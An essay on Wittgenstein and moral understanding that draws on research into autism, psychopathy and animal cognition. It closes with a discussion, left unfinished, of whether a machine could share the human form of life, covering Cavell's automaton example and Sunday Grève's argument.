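Wittgenstein constantly writes of what "we" say and do. In "Wittgenstein and Idealism" (1974), the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams asked who this "we" is. It might be one group of people among others, whom an anthropologist could study, but Williams thought that Wittgenstein often needs a "we" that includes everyone who could understand anything at all. Wittgenstein had written in the *Tractatus* that the limits of my language mean the limits of my world. According to Boncompagni, Williams believed that in the later work the limits of *our* language mean the limits of *our* world. Nobody could look at a limit of this kind from outside it.

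The American philosopher Jonathan Lear developed the idea in "The Disappearing 'We'" (1984). We can say that seven and five make twelve, and add that this is so because we are "so minded", meaning that we share certain interests and a sense of what is natural. This explanation seems to make arithmetic depend on us. Lear replies that being minded in some other way is not a real possibility for us, because when we try to think it through, we find nothing coherent. If so, "we" does not distinguish us from anyone and drops out of the statement, leaving only that seven and five make twelve.

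In *Wittgenstein's Disappearing Idealism*, Rogonyan explains that such readings were meant to protect Wittgenstein from relativism, and sets out McDowell's objections to them. Boncompagni reports a simpler objection from Malcolm, who argued that Wittgenstein's "we" always refers to a definite group of people, and that we can understand other groups even though we have to use our own language.

Malcolm's reading is more plausible for moral words. We can easily describe the people who laugh at stomach-ache but pity a wound, so our pity for both distinguishes us from them. We also know how a person might come to move from one group to the other. Naomi Scheman, an American philosopher whom Boncompagni also discusses, argues that people can criticise a form of life from its margins, without leaving it. A servant or an immigrant may see the harm done by a household's idea of loyalty because she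 only partly belongs to the household.

Lear's point does have a use in ethics, against the claim that only human beings *could* have moral understanding. If we cannot describe any alternative, that claim reflects the limits of our imagination, not the limits of what the world could contain. In one of his last notes, Wittgenstein hesitates over a much smaller change. He imagines redefining a lie as whatever moves the needle of a lie detector, replacing our uncertain judgments of people's faces and voices with an exact test. He asks whether we would change our way of living if someone provided this for us, and replies, "And how could I answer that?"

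### Reading faces, and failing to

Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate and deal with others, in ways and degrees that vary widely. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking connected it with Wittgenstein in "Autistic Autobiography" (2009). He began with the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's observation that we usually see at once what other people feel or intend. We can see a child hesitate in front of a dog, for example, without having to infer it. Köhler called such direct understanding "the common property and practice of mankind", and Hacking thought many of Wittgenstein's remarks on other minds derive from him.

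Hacking replied that many autistic people do not see at a glance what others feel or intend, and have to work it out. The American animal scientist Temple Grandin told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that she felt like an anthropologist on Mars. She had built up a mental library of how people behave and used it to predict what they would do next. Hacking thought there was little ready-made language for autistic experience, because our ordinary words for feelings and intentions developed among people who read each other at a glance. He believed that autobiographies such as Grandin's were creating that language.

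Autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty understanding each other. Damian Milton, an autistic British sociologist, named this the "double empathy problem" in "On the Ontological Status of Autism" (2012). He argued that psychologists tend to blame the autistic person for misunderstandings, though neither person has much insight into the other. Autistic people experience such misunderstandings constantly, whereas most non-autistic people are surprised by them.

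Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues tested part of this in 2016. They filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to one of four events, such as hearing a joke or receiving compliments. Non-autistic viewers then watched the films and guessed what had happened, and they did worse when the person on the screen was autistic. In a 2017 study by Noah Sasson and colleagues, non-autistic people formed less favourable first impressions of autistic speakers from short recordings, but not from transcripts. How the speakers looked and sounded apparently put them off.

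In *Zettel* §371 Wittgenstein asks what a society made up entirely of deaf people would be like, and calls this an important question. Catherine Crompton and colleagues asked something similar on a small scale in "Autistic Peer-to-Peer Information Transfer Is Highly Effective" (2020). They arranged 72 adults in nine chains of eight, of which three were all autistic, three all non-autistic, and three mixed. The first person in each chain heard a story and told it to the next, who passed it on. The autistic chains kept as much of the story as the non-autistic ones. The mixed chains lost details significantly faster, and their participants reported less rapport.

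This seemed to support Milton strongly, but nine chains is a small sample. Crompton and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 adults in "Information Transfer Within and Between Autistic and Non-Autistic People" (2025). The autistic chains again did as well as the non-autistic ones, but this time the mixed chains did just as well. People still tended to prefer partners from their own group. The larger study confirms that autistic people communicate well with each other, and counts against the idea that information gets lost whenever the two groups talk.

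This is mixed evidence for the claim about recognition. People who do not read each other's faces easily may feel awkward together and misjudge each other's motives, which matters when one of them is deciding whether the other is sorry. But they can convey what they mean in words. The experiments did not test comforting a friend or settling a quarrel, which are much harder than retelling a story.

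### Moral concern without typical empathy

Hume thought that morality depends on sympathy, by which we come to share one another's feelings. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism as a counterexample in "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002). She accepted that autistic people and psychopaths both lack ordinary empathy, but many autistic people are conscientious. They want to know what they ought to do, try to treat others fairly, and are troubled to find that they have hurt someone without noticing.

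Kennett concluded that empathy cannot be what makes someone a moral agent. She held that a moral agent is a person who can be moved directly by the thought that something is a reason. An autistic woman who learns that her blunt remark upset a colleague takes his distress as a reason to apologise, even if she did not feel it herself. Kennett's view is closer to Kant's than to Hume's, since Kant described a grieving man who helped others from duty.

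Replying in "Varieties of Moral Agency" (2008), the philosopher Victoria McGeer agreed that autistic people can be moral agents but doubted that reason alone explains it. Many of them have a strong need for order, which helps them cope with a social world they find confusing. McGeer thinks this need feeds their concern for rules and fairness, so feeling still plays a part, though not the feeling Hume had in mind. She distinguishes three sources of moral concern: care for other people's well-being, concern for one's place in a social group, and a wish for life as a whole to have order and meaning. Most people draw on all three, in varying proportions.

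McGeer is probably right that nobody becomes conscientious without caring about something. But Kant allowed for a feeling of respect that reason produces, so the presence of feeling does not refute Kennett. A stronger objection would be that autistic people's concern for fairness is only a liking for tidy rules. If that were true, someone who found that his rule was hurting another person should be content as long as everyone followed it, but the people Kennett describes are not content.

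Later research casts doubt on Kennett's premise that autistic people lack empathy. Psychologists now distinguish working out what someone feels from being moved by it, and autistic people often have trouble only with working it out. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) measured brain responses to another person's pain and found them weaker in people who had difficulty identifying their own emotions, whether or not they were autistic. If many autistic people do feel for those who suffer, they are not examples of morality without empathy, and they share more of the natural responses described in *Zettel* §540 than Kennett supposed.

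On either account, the case weakens the claim that having moral understanding requires the *typical* human responses. People can reach a sound judgment about a hurt colleague in different ways, one by seeing his face fall and another by remembering what he said last week. The case does not show that moral understanding is possible without any shared background, because autistic people also feel pain, have families and grow up hearing others call things unfair. It is also little evidence against the claim about acquiring moral understanding, although some children may need explanations where others can learn from a frown.

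### Knowing what others call wrong

Psychopathy is a condition marked by callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. Psychopaths have human parents, and most learned to speak in the ordinary way. They use words such as "wrong" fluently. James Blair, a British psychologist, examined how well they understand such words in "A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality" (1995). He used what psychologists call the *moral–conventional distinction*, which children recognise from an early age. Children say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it.

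Blair interviewed ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure British hospitals. He described moral and conventional transgressions and asked whether each was wrong, how bad it was, why it was bad, and whether it would still be wrong if the rules permitted it. The other offenders distinguished between the two kinds, but the psychopaths did not. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention harm to the victim when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair had proposed that the sight of distress normally checks aggression, and that children without this response never learn to treat harm as a special kind of wrong. A year later he found that autistic children do make the distinction, which fits Kennett's contrast between the two groups.

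In Blair's 1995 study, psychopaths said that breaking a convention would be wrong even if the rules allowed it, so they treated talking in class like hitting. Blair had predicted that they would treat moral rules as mere conventions. He suggested that they were trying to show how much they had reformed. If so, their answers are poor evidence of what they understood.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove this difficulty in "Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?" (2012). They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them how many would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them. A prisoner who called everything morally wrong to make a good impression would therefore make many mistakes. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some components of the score did, and so did intelligence. The researchers concluded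 that there was not enough evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

Blair's result, if it held up, would support the claim that moral understanding requires a natural response to suffering. Aharoni and colleagues' study, which used a much larger group and a better test, weakens that support considerably. But sorting acts correctly is only part of moral understanding. A man may know which acts other people call wrong the way an atheist knows which foods a religion forbids. To show that he also grasps *why* they are wrong, he would have to judge unfamiliar cases and give reasons that go beyond the verdicts he has learned, and a list with a fixed number of right answers does not test this.

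In *Zettel* §350, Wittgenstein writes that a law presupposes many things about the people it applies to. If a court had to judge a being who deviated entirely from ordinary human beings, deciding whether he had acted with evil intent would be impossible, not just difficult. Psychopaths are nowhere near that different from the rest of us. Juries regularly decide whether a psychopath meant to kill from the usual evidence, such as a lie told to the police or a knife bought the day before.

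## Whether animals can share in human moral life

Autistic people, psychopaths and the Utku all have human parents and grow up among people who talk. Animals are a harder test for the argument from shared biology and upbringing because their biology is different, though some have lived in human families from infancy. An animal may also deserve kindness without understanding what kindness is, so whether animals deserve moral concern and whether they can share in moral understanding are separate questions.

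### The talking lion

"If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it," Wittgenstein writes in PPF §327, without explanation. Barnes (2018), in *Why humans need to rethink their place in the animal kingdom*, calls the remark rubbish if it means that people and lions have no common ground for a conversation, and points out that he has spent more time with lions than Wittgenstein had. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, quotes another critic, who thinks Wittgenstein might have changed his mind if he had got off his couch and watched some animals. These critics are right about ordinary lions, since anyone can understand a lion that growls over a carcass. Baron, in *If a Lion Could Talk*, adds that a lion with human mental capacities would be harder to understand than an ordinary one, because it might be joking when it threatened to eat Wittgenstein.

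Baker and Hacker take Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion to mean that a lion's natural behaviour is too unlike ours for any noise it made to count as speech. On this reading, the talking lion of a fairy tale is really a human being in the shape of a lion. Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, finds the point plausible but doubts that Wittgenstein was making it, since someone who wanted to say that time travel is impossible would hardly say that a time traveller could not reach the eighteenth century. Hans-Johann Glock suggests that lions might have a language of growls and roars that we could never learn. Schroeder replies that Wittgenstein speaks of failing to understand the lion, not its language, and that in PI §207 he denies that noises nobody could learn to understand would be a language.

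Schroeder's own reading, based on the neighbouring remarks and the manuscripts, is that Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that understanding someone means seeing what goes on inside him. In one manuscript, Wittgenstein adds after the remark about the lion that we would not necessarily understand someone even if he expressed everything "within him". Such a person gets angry when we see no reason to and is unmoved by what excites us. Schroeder's example is a male lion that takes over a pride and kills his predecessor's cubs. If the lion announced that he was about to kill them, we would not understand him any better.

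We can predict what someone will do without understanding them. Schroeder recalls a Monty Python sketch in which a bed salesman puts a bag over his head whenever he hears the word "mattress". The customers soon learn to expect this but still can't make sense of it. Sometimes we understand people because we see how their actions serve their aims. In a more demanding sense, we understand them only if we can *follow* them, that is, imagine doing the same ourselves. Schroeder thinks this requires some agreement in taste and moral attitude.

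This reading fits the text best, though a lion that said more could help us understand him better than Schroeder allows. He might explain that he wants cubs of his own, and that the lionesses will not mate while they are nursing another male's. We would then see his reason, even if we could not imagine acting on it. On this reading, the remark is also a poor basis for any claim about species, since Wittgenstein's other example of people he could not understand, in a note from 1948, was Englishwomen. A shepherd may well understand his dog more easily than his neighbour. *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats* (Sandis 2015) contrasts Wittgenstein's public optimism about knowing other minds with his private pessimism about understanding other people.

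### The dog that cannot pretend

In PI §250 Wittgenstein asks why a dog can't simulate pain, and whether it is too honest. He says we might teach it to howl on certain occasions as if it were in pain, but "the right surroundings" for real simulation would still be missing.

A schoolboy who fakes a stomach-ache on the morning of a test has these surroundings. He knows that his mother will keep him at home if she believes him, and he has to remember not to run about when his friends come by. If she finds out, she will be angry that he lied and may doubt him next time. A dog that hurt its paw and got a lot of petting might go on limping after the paw has healed. It benefits from the limp, as the boy does from his groans, but it has no reputation for truthfulness to lose, and nobody would expect it to confess.

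The remark is therefore not about a dog's intelligence. Wittgenstein says elsewhere that a dog can be neither a hypocrite nor sincere (PPF §363). He also writes that lying is a language-game that needs to be learned like any other (PI §249), so a baby starts in the same position as the dog but will grow into the surroundings the dog lacks.

Some parts of moral life also require thinking about particular future times. In PPF §1 Wittgenstein allows that a dog can believe its master is at the door, but asks whether it can also believe that he will come the day after tomorrow. A dog may wait by the door every evening, but nothing it does would show whether it expected him on Thursday or on Friday. So although the dog can be disappointed, it cannot hold anyone to a promise for Thursday.

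Whether dogs have a form of life of their own depends partly on how the term is defined. Baker and Hacker say they don't, because they count only ways of living that include language, whereas Moyal-Sharrock readily speaks of a canine form of life. Under either definition, it is still an open question what happens when an animal grows up within the human form of life.

### Gua and Donald

In 1931 the American psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her with their ten-month-old son, Donald. For nine months they dressed, fed and cuddled the two alike and tested them on the same tasks. They described the results in *The Ape and the Child* (1933).

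Gua learned to drink from a glass and eat with a spoon sooner than Donald, and in the early months she responded to more spoken requests. By the end Donald had overtaken her, responding to 107 words and phrases compared with her 95. Gua never spoke a word, although Winthrop Kellogg spent months trying to teach her to say "papa". Donald, however, began to imitate the bark she gave when she saw food.

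The evidence is limited because it comes from one ape and one child, observed by the child's parents. Chimpanzees also mature faster than children, which helps explain Gua's early lead. Her failure to speak is little evidence of what she understood, because chimpanzees have poor control over their voices. Still, the two shared a home and were treated similarly, and only Donald learned to talk, so upbringing alone does not explain the difference.

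Gua tried to kiss people after they scolded her, and calmed down once they accepted the kiss. She evidently cared about making up, which is part of apologising. But an apology also expresses regret for a wrong, and Gua's kisses don't show whether she regretted what she had done or only wanted the anger to stop.

### Kanzi and the spoken sentences

Kanzi, a bonobo born in 1980, avoided the difficulty with speech by using a keyboard of symbols that stood for words. Researchers near Atlanta had tried to teach the symbols to his adoptive mother, Matata, who had grown up in the wild, but she learned only a handful. Kanzi, who had played around her during the lessons, learned many of them without being taught, and he also came to understand spoken English.

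In *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child* (1993), Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues compared Kanzi, an eight-year-old bonobo, with Alia, a girl of about two. Each heard 660 spoken requests. Many were odd, such as a request to feed tomato to a ball, so that neither could work out what to do from how the objects are normally used. Kanzi carried out 72 per cent correctly and Alia 66 per cent. In the later trials the speaker stayed out of sight so that neither could follow a glance or a gesture, and the scores were 74 and 65 per cent.

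The linguist Robert Truswell re-examined the results in 2017 and found a large gap on requests to fetch two things. Kanzi succeeded 22 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for Alia. He often brought just one. Truswell concluded that Kanzi understood words and made some use of their order, but did not group them into phrases as people do. Their ages also matter, because Kanzi was four times as old as Alia and near the limit of what he would achieve, while she was just beginning to learn to talk.

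In an earlier study of Kanzi's own use of the keyboard, Patricia Greenfield and Savage-Rumbaugh found that about 96 per cent of his messages were requests. Small children ask for things constantly, but they also point things out, tell on their brothers and complain that something isn't fair. This difference bears on morals because someone who uses words almost entirely to get things has little occasion to say what another person ought to have done.

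### Kanzi's upbringing as initiation

Pär Segerdahl, a Swedish philosopher, wrote *Kanzi's Primal Language: The Cultural Initiation of Primates into Language* (2005) with William Fields and Savage-Rumbaugh, who had both worked with Kanzi for years. They argue that earlier projects failed because researchers drilled apes in signs as a laboratory task. Kanzi's companions instead used symbols with him in activities he already cared about. They walked with him through a forest with food at various places, and used the keyboard to discuss where to go, what to eat and whom to visit.

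The three regard the result as a culture that bonobos and people made together, and to which the people also had to adapt. This is close to what Cavell calls initiation, in which an adult acts as an example and takes the learner's efforts seriously. Wittgenstein also allows for this possibility. In PI §25 he rejects the idea that animals don't talk because they cannot think, and says that they simply do not use language, "if we disregard the most primitive forms of language".

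Much of their evidence consists of stories told by people who were devoted to Kanzi and may have read too much into what he did. The contrast with Matata is harder to dismiss, but she was an adult when her lessons began, so her age may have held her back as much as her earlier life. Taken with Gua's case, it suggests that biology and upbringing both count. Gua and Donald ended up far apart even though they shared a home, which points to the difference in species. Species can't explain the gap between Kanzi and Matata, but their different childhoods might. None of this shows that the biology has to be human, since Kanzi got further than anyone had expected.

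### Imaginary juice

Kanzi also took part in experiments on make-believe. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (2026), Bastos and Krupenye report that he correctly identified where pretend objects were, for example after someone poured imaginary "juice" between containers. Antonio Osuna Mascaró, a specialist in animal cognition, told Science Media Centre Spain (2026) that this is some of the clearest experimental evidence so far that an animal can represent something it knows to be unreal. Earlier evidence consisted only of anecdotes, such as chimpanzees playing with invisible cubes or treating sticks as dolls.

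The psychologist Paul Harris was more cautious. He told Live Science (*Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*) that Kanzi followed a pretence people had set up, whereas two-year-olds routinely start one themselves by drinking from an empty cup. It is also unclear how much Kanzi owed to his upbringing. Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that he died in March 2025, aged 44, and that the researchers hope to test apes without his training. If those apes succeed too, Kanzi's human companions may have only given him a way to show an ability he already had.

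The result does not refute Wittgenstein's remark about the dog. Pretending that a cup holds juice deceives nobody, because both players know it is empty. Shamming pain requires somebody who believes the pain is real and would feel cheated to learn otherwise. But make-believe is one of the things a child learns on the way to shamming pain, and Kanzi had apparently learned some of it.

### Hearne on what a dog may demand

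Vicki Hearne (1946–2001) was an American poet and a professional trainer of dogs and horses. In *Who did you say was dumb?*, a 1987 review, Midgley welcomed her as a trainer who had also studied Wittgenstein closely, and who could therefore answer the "behaviourist boloney" that people talked about animals. Hearne's *Adam's Task* (1986) begins with the way trainers speak. They call a dog honest, brave or responsible, though a scientist who studies behaviour will say these are only figures of speech. Hearne noticed that trainers who talked this way got results, and she thought their words described something real.

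Hearne explains how to train a young pointer called Salty. At first the trainer gives no orders. She walks with Salty on a long line and changes direction without warning, so that Salty learns to watch her. She teaches Salty to sit only after that. "Sit" becomes a word they share once both of them can get it wrong, Salty by wandering off, and the trainer by giving the order carelessly or correcting Salty for failing to do something she never learned. Hearne holds that nobody has a right to command a dog unless they are also willing to obey it, meaning that they answer to what the dog understands and needs.

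Tracking shows this more clearly, because only the dog can smell the trail. A handler who is sure the lost child went left, and drags the dog away from a scent leading right, has failed in her part of the work. The dog needs a handler who will trust her, just as the handler needs a dog who won't abandon the trail for a rabbit.

Cavell responded in a letter that Hearne prints in the book. He was struck by her account of horses, which feel a rider's fear or hesitation through the saddle before the rider admits it to himself. He wrote that the horse is "a rebuke to our unreadiness to be understood", reversing the philosopher's usual question of how we could know what an animal feels. He thought we resist the idea that the animal knows something about us because we would rather keep our fears to ourselves.

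The story of Clever Hans supports him on this. Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do sums by tapping his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans knew no arithmetic and was watching his questioners, who moved their heads very slightly when he reached the right number. Hans could read people from movements they didn't know they were making, although people usually tell the story to show how little he understood.

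### Whether the dog is only conditioned

According to behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner, an animal repeats what has brought rewards and avoids what has brought punishment. The Philosopher cites an old behaviourist saying that a dog has one paw for each of its thoughts: food, food, sex and food. On this view, talk of a dog's honesty or respect adds nothing to an explanation of its behaviour.

Conditioning explains much of Salty's training. Hearne worked in the tradition of William Koehler, whose methods included pinching a dog's ear until it took hold of the object it was to fetch. Her best evidence, that a dog stops cooperating with an unfair handler, also fits Skinner's view, since behaviour breaks down when rewards and punishments follow no pattern. As a trainer, Hearne also had an obvious interest in believing that dogs accepted her authority.

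A dog's familiar guilty look is an unreliable sign of conscience. In 2009 the American psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested 14 dogs by having their owners forbid them to eat a biscuit and then leave the room. She sometimes misled the owners about what had happened. The dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the biscuit. The look seems to be a response to an angry person, which the owners had mistaken for remorse.

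Other findings fit the simple view less well. In the same year, Friederike Range and colleagues in Vienna asked pairs of dogs to give a paw. If only one dog got food, the other soon refused, and did so sooner than unrewarded dogs tested alone. So the dogs were responding to what their partner got as well as to what they got themselves. But they didn't object when they got bread and their partner got sausage. Objecting to getting nothing while another dog is fed falls far short of recognizing that a third dog has been treated unfairly.

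If the objection rests only on how the dog learned, it would also apply to people. Children learn to say "thank you" by drill too, and nobody concludes that an adult's gratitude is a conditioned reflex. We should judge an ability by what the learner can do with it. Nagase (2026), in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, proposes that an ability is rational to the extent that its owner can improve it by using the relations between features of a situation. He thinks this rationality comes in degrees and is not unique to humans. On this view, a sheepdog that learns to keep its distance from a nervous ewe, because crowding her scatters the flock, would be rational to some degree.

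Hearne is therefore right that "only conditioned" is too poor a description of a good working dog. It is less certain that the relation is moral on both sides. The trainer can ask herself whether she was fair to Salty, but nothing suggests that Salty, who can refuse to work, asks herself the same about her trainer. Goodman (2016), in *Thinking about Animals*, follows the American philosopher Cora Diamond in discussing a later essay by Hearne about animals that are captive, free-ranging or "at liberty" (a trainers' term for working without restraint). He finds Hearne's insights close to the pragmatists' account of knowledge. One can accept that working with animals teaches people things about them that watching could not, without deciding that the animals are moral agents.

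### Diamond on eating people

Even if animals cannot take a full part in moral understanding, there may still be limits on how people may treat them. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that suffering counts equally whoever suffers it. Some human beings are less capable of reasoning than a pig. If we would not raise them for food, he argued, raising pigs for food shows a prejudice in favour of our own species, which he called *speciesism*.

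Diamond, who was a vegetarian, thought this was the wrong way to argue for the conclusion. In "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978) she points out that we do not eat amputated limbs or our dead, even when the dead were killed in accidents and their flesh would be good to eat. If eating people were wrong only because it harmed their interests, there would be nothing wrong with eating them in cases where it harmed nobody. Diamond concludes that it is part of our idea of a person that a person is not something to eat. We do not infer this from the capacities we find human beings to have. We give people names and hold funerals for them, and we learn the difference between human beings and animals partly by sitting at a table where we eat animals.

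The same holds for pets. A family that lets a rabbit into the house and names it won't eat it, regardless of how intelligent it is. Diamond thinks people can extend this way of seeing to other animals by regarding them as *fellow creatures*, which are alive and mortal like us and may keep us company. She finds this view in a poem by Walter de la Mare about a titmouse that comes to feed and flies off again. It also shows in ordinary behaviour, as when a farmer who will send his pigs to slaughter is disgusted to see a boy torment one.

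Diamond explains better than Singer why cannibalism horrifies us, but her approach is weaker against someone who has no such feeling for animals. If he sees a pig only as food, Singer can still tell him that its suffering is a reason to stop treating it that way, whatever he feels. The masters in Wittgenstein's example, who laughed at the idea that their slaves had souls, show how badly people can fare when their protection depends on how others see them. Diamond can answer that such people may know that their victims suffer and remain unmoved, so pointing out another fact about the victims' capacities is unlikely to help. She may be right about what would persuade them, but the suffering is still a reason to stop.

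Many philosophers try to settle what we owe to animals by comparing their mental capacities with ours, while others think this comparison causes serious moral and conceptual problems. Burley (2020), in *We Are Human Beings, and We Value Human Life*, examines this dispute by comparing Diamond with Glock. The two approaches are less opposed in practice, since the farmer's disgust would make no sense if pigs could not feel pain.

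### Crary on seeing animals

The American philosopher Alice Crary goes further in *Inside Ethics* (2016). She thinks that only someone who already has a sense of what matters in an animal's life can see some of the facts about its mind. She therefore rejects the assumption, shared by Singer and Diamond's other opponents, that we can establish the facts about an animal in neutral terms and then decide what they require of us. A list of a dog's movements, for example, would not show that it is playing at fighting. To see that, one has to know something about what play and injury mean to dogs.

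Novels can therefore teach us about animals as well as stir our feelings. Crary discusses J. M. Coetzee's *Disgrace*, in which a disgraced professor helps at a clinic that puts down unwanted dogs. He begins taking the bodies to the incinerator himself, so that the workmen will not beat the stiff legs with shovels to make them fit. The dogs can no longer be hurt, but a reader who understands why he does this has learned something about them as well as about him.

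Crary also disputes McDowell's view that only human beings have concepts. In "Dogs and Concepts" (2012) she argues that someone can accept most of what he says about concepts and still allow that some animals have them.

Crary's account makes good sense of Hearne's experience, but it needs a safeguard. Horowitz's dog owners had paid affectionate attention to their dogs for years, and they still saw guilt that wasn't there. Crary could reply that the experiment corrected them with a better description of the same kind, that the dog was trying to appease someone angry. That reply is fair as long as anyone who claims to see what matters to an animal is willing to let a test like this prove her wrong.

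### Being owed concern and being a partner

In §284 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks us to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, which seems impossible. He then asks us to look at a wriggling fly, and pain at once seems to have a foothold. That is enough reason for moral concern, so a man who pulls the legs off a crab wrongs it, even though the crab understands nothing about cruelty. We likewise already accept that babies are owed good treatment before they understand cruelty.

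Being a partner in moral understanding takes much more. A partner can judge new cases, say why an act was wrong, and accept or dispute the reasons others give. Nobody has yet shown that an animal can do this. Kanzi could follow hundreds of new sentences, but there is no record of him arguing that someone had treated a third party badly.

Some animals may share in part of human moral life. In 1964 Jules Masserman and colleagues in Chicago trained rhesus monkeys to pull a chain for food, then set the chain to give another monkey an electric shock. Most of the monkeys came to avoid that chain, and one went without food for twelve days rather than pull it. They may simply have disliked seeing and hearing a monkey in distress, but if so, they gave up food they badly wanted rather than looking away. The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that an animal can act from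 concern for another without being able to examine its reasons, and so without being responsible for its actions. This seems a fair description of the monkeys if they acted from concern.

Nagase thinks language makes the deepest difference here, because it brings people into a shared life in which they matter to one another and also have a say in what matters. An old dog with a tumour may matter a great deal to her owner, but she can't tell him whether the operation would be worth it to her, or reproach him afterwards for choosing it, so he has to decide for her.

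## Whether a machine could share the human form of life

A machine might talk well without being alive, unlike the old dog with a tumour, who is alive and feels pain but cannot talk. The question is whether any machine that anyone could ever build could share the human form of life. If one could, human biology would be only how people happen to acquire the responses that moral understanding needs.

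### What "behaves like" requires

In PI §281 Wittgenstein writes that we can say only of a living human being, and of what "resembles (behaves like)" one, that it has sensations, sees or is blind, is conscious or unconscious. "Living" describes the human being with whom we compare other things, and it doesn't follow that whatever resembles a human being must be alive too. In §283 he leaves "living" out and says that only what behaves like a human being can be said to have pains.

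In these remarks, Wittgenstein contrasts living things with stones and corpses. He observes in §284 that all our reactions to the living differ from our reactions to the dead. An objector protests that this can't be simply because the living move in certain ways and the dead do not. Wittgenstein answers that this is a transition "from quantity to quality". Many small differences in movement can add up to a difference in kind, just as water that gets steadily warmer eventually boils. Sunday Grève (2023), in *Artificial Forms of Life*, concludes that Wittgenstein did not regard being alive as something a thing needs in addition to lifelike behaviour.

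This is a fair reading of §284, but Sunday Grève also thinks Wittgenstein allowed that people could meaningfully, and perhaps truly, say that a machine thinks. He relies on §360, where Wittgenstein remarks that we say "it thinks" only of human beings and what is like them, and then adds dolls and perhaps ghosts. The dolls complicate this evidence, because in §282 Wittgenstein calls talk of a doll's pain a secondary use of the word. A girl who says her doll has a stomach-ache learned about stomach-aches from people, and she doesn't expect anyone to call a doctor. So the text leaves open whether a machine could be said to think.

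To "behave like" a human being also takes more than wincing at the right moment, since grief and hope are patterns that run through days and years. A machine that needed nothing could not get hungry, snap at a colleague because of it and later apologise. Biology might therefore still matter even if the test is behaviour, because so much of what people do comes from needing food, warmth and sleep. But it isn't obvious that only living cells could give a machine needs.

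In §420 Wittgenstein asks whether he can imagine that the people around him are automata, without consciousness, though they behave as usual. Alone in his room, he can picture them going about with a fixed stare, as if in a trance. He then suggests trying to keep this idea in mind in the street, and saying of some children that all their liveliness is mere automatism. He says the words will either become empty or produce an uncanny feeling. He compares this with seeing the crossbars of a window as a swastika, which one can do for a moment without learning anything about the window. Evidently we can't drop our attitude towards a soul just by deciding to. But the children are human, so the remark leaves open what someone should think if he had good reason to believe he was looking at an automaton.

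### The craftsman's garden

Cavell imagines such a case in Part Four of *The Claim of Reason*. He is visiting a craftsman, and what looks like a man is sitting in the garden. The craftsman takes off the figure's hat and opens its clothes to show that he made it. It has a dummy's head and clockwork in its chest. At this stage Cavell has no doubt about how to treat it, and admires it as he would an ingenious clock.

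On later visits the figure moves more smoothly, its skin is more like human skin, and its insides look less like clockwork and more like a human body's. Between visits, the craftsman can try to add whatever the visitor found lacking. Then one day the craftsman, barely able to contain his excitement, goes to open the figure with a knife, and it struggles and cries out that it hurts too much and that it is sick of being a guinea pig. Cavell asks whether the visitor should intervene, and on whose behalf.

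If the visitor looks inside again and finds some unfamiliar material, he will have learned how the figure works, but he will still have to decide whether this is how a dummy imitates pain or how this creature feels it. Earlier in the book, Cavell argues that criteria tell us *what* something is, not that it really exists. An actor who clutches his stomach and groans meets the criteria for pain, in the sense that he is acting pain rather than boredom or fear. The figure's cries meet them too. No additional criterion separates real pain from every possible imitation, so the visitor has not overlooked any decisive evidence.

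The visitor must still respond in some way. Cavell uses the word *acknowledgment* for treating another's pain as something that makes a claim on me. A man who says "I know it hurts" and goes on reading his newspaper is right about the pain but fails to acknowledge it. The visitor acknowledges the figure if he seizes the craftsman's arm and refuses to if he applauds. Cavell thinks we bear the same responsibility towards human beings, though we seldom notice it because we seldom hesitate with them.

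Some discoveries would make a difference, however. If an assistant behind the hedge were controlling the figure remotely and speaking through a loudspeaker, the pleas would be the assistant's. If the figure cried out only at the sight of a knife, and would stand calmly in a fire, its cry would have little to do with pain. The visitor ought to look for such evidence of how the cry fits with everything else the figure does. Cavell's point applies once there is no more of it to find. It then seems much worse to applaud wrongly than to intervene wrongly, since the craftsman would lose no more than an afternoon if the visitor stopped the demonstration.

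### Sunday Grève's argument

Sunday Grève tries to show that a machine could have *human mindedness*, the sort of mind typical of human beings. By "machine" he means a digital computer made mainly of non-living materials such as silicon or plastic. He argues against what he calls the *biological objection*, which holds that machines cannot have human mindedness because it requires being alive and machines are not alive.

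The American philosopher John Searle comes close to this view when he compares understanding to photosynthesis. He thinks both depend on a certain chemistry, though some other chemistry might perhaps produce the same result. Thomas Fuchs, a German psychiatrist and philosopher, holds that consciousness exists in the first place to keep an organism alive through hunger, thirst, pain and pleasure, and that all higher thought depends on this. Sunday Grève argues that a machine could probably meet the requirements for human mindedness, whatever they turn out to be. He does not attack either premise of the objection. His argument has roughly five steps.

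1. A form of life is a pattern of activity. People abstract such patterns from living things, but something that isn't alive could show the same pattern.
2. A state of mind is the state it is because of its place in a pattern of this kind.
3. So a being that shared the whole human pattern would have human mindedness.
4. A machine could share the whole human pattern.
5. So a machine could have human mindedness.

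The second step comes from PI §584. A man sits in his room hoping that a friend will bring him some money. If we could cut out one minute of this and put it in a world without money, what happened in that minute would no longer be the same hope. Sunday Grève infers that everything in human life is specific to it. A dog's fear, for instance, is not human fear with something missing, and no animal we know of shares any part of the human form of life.

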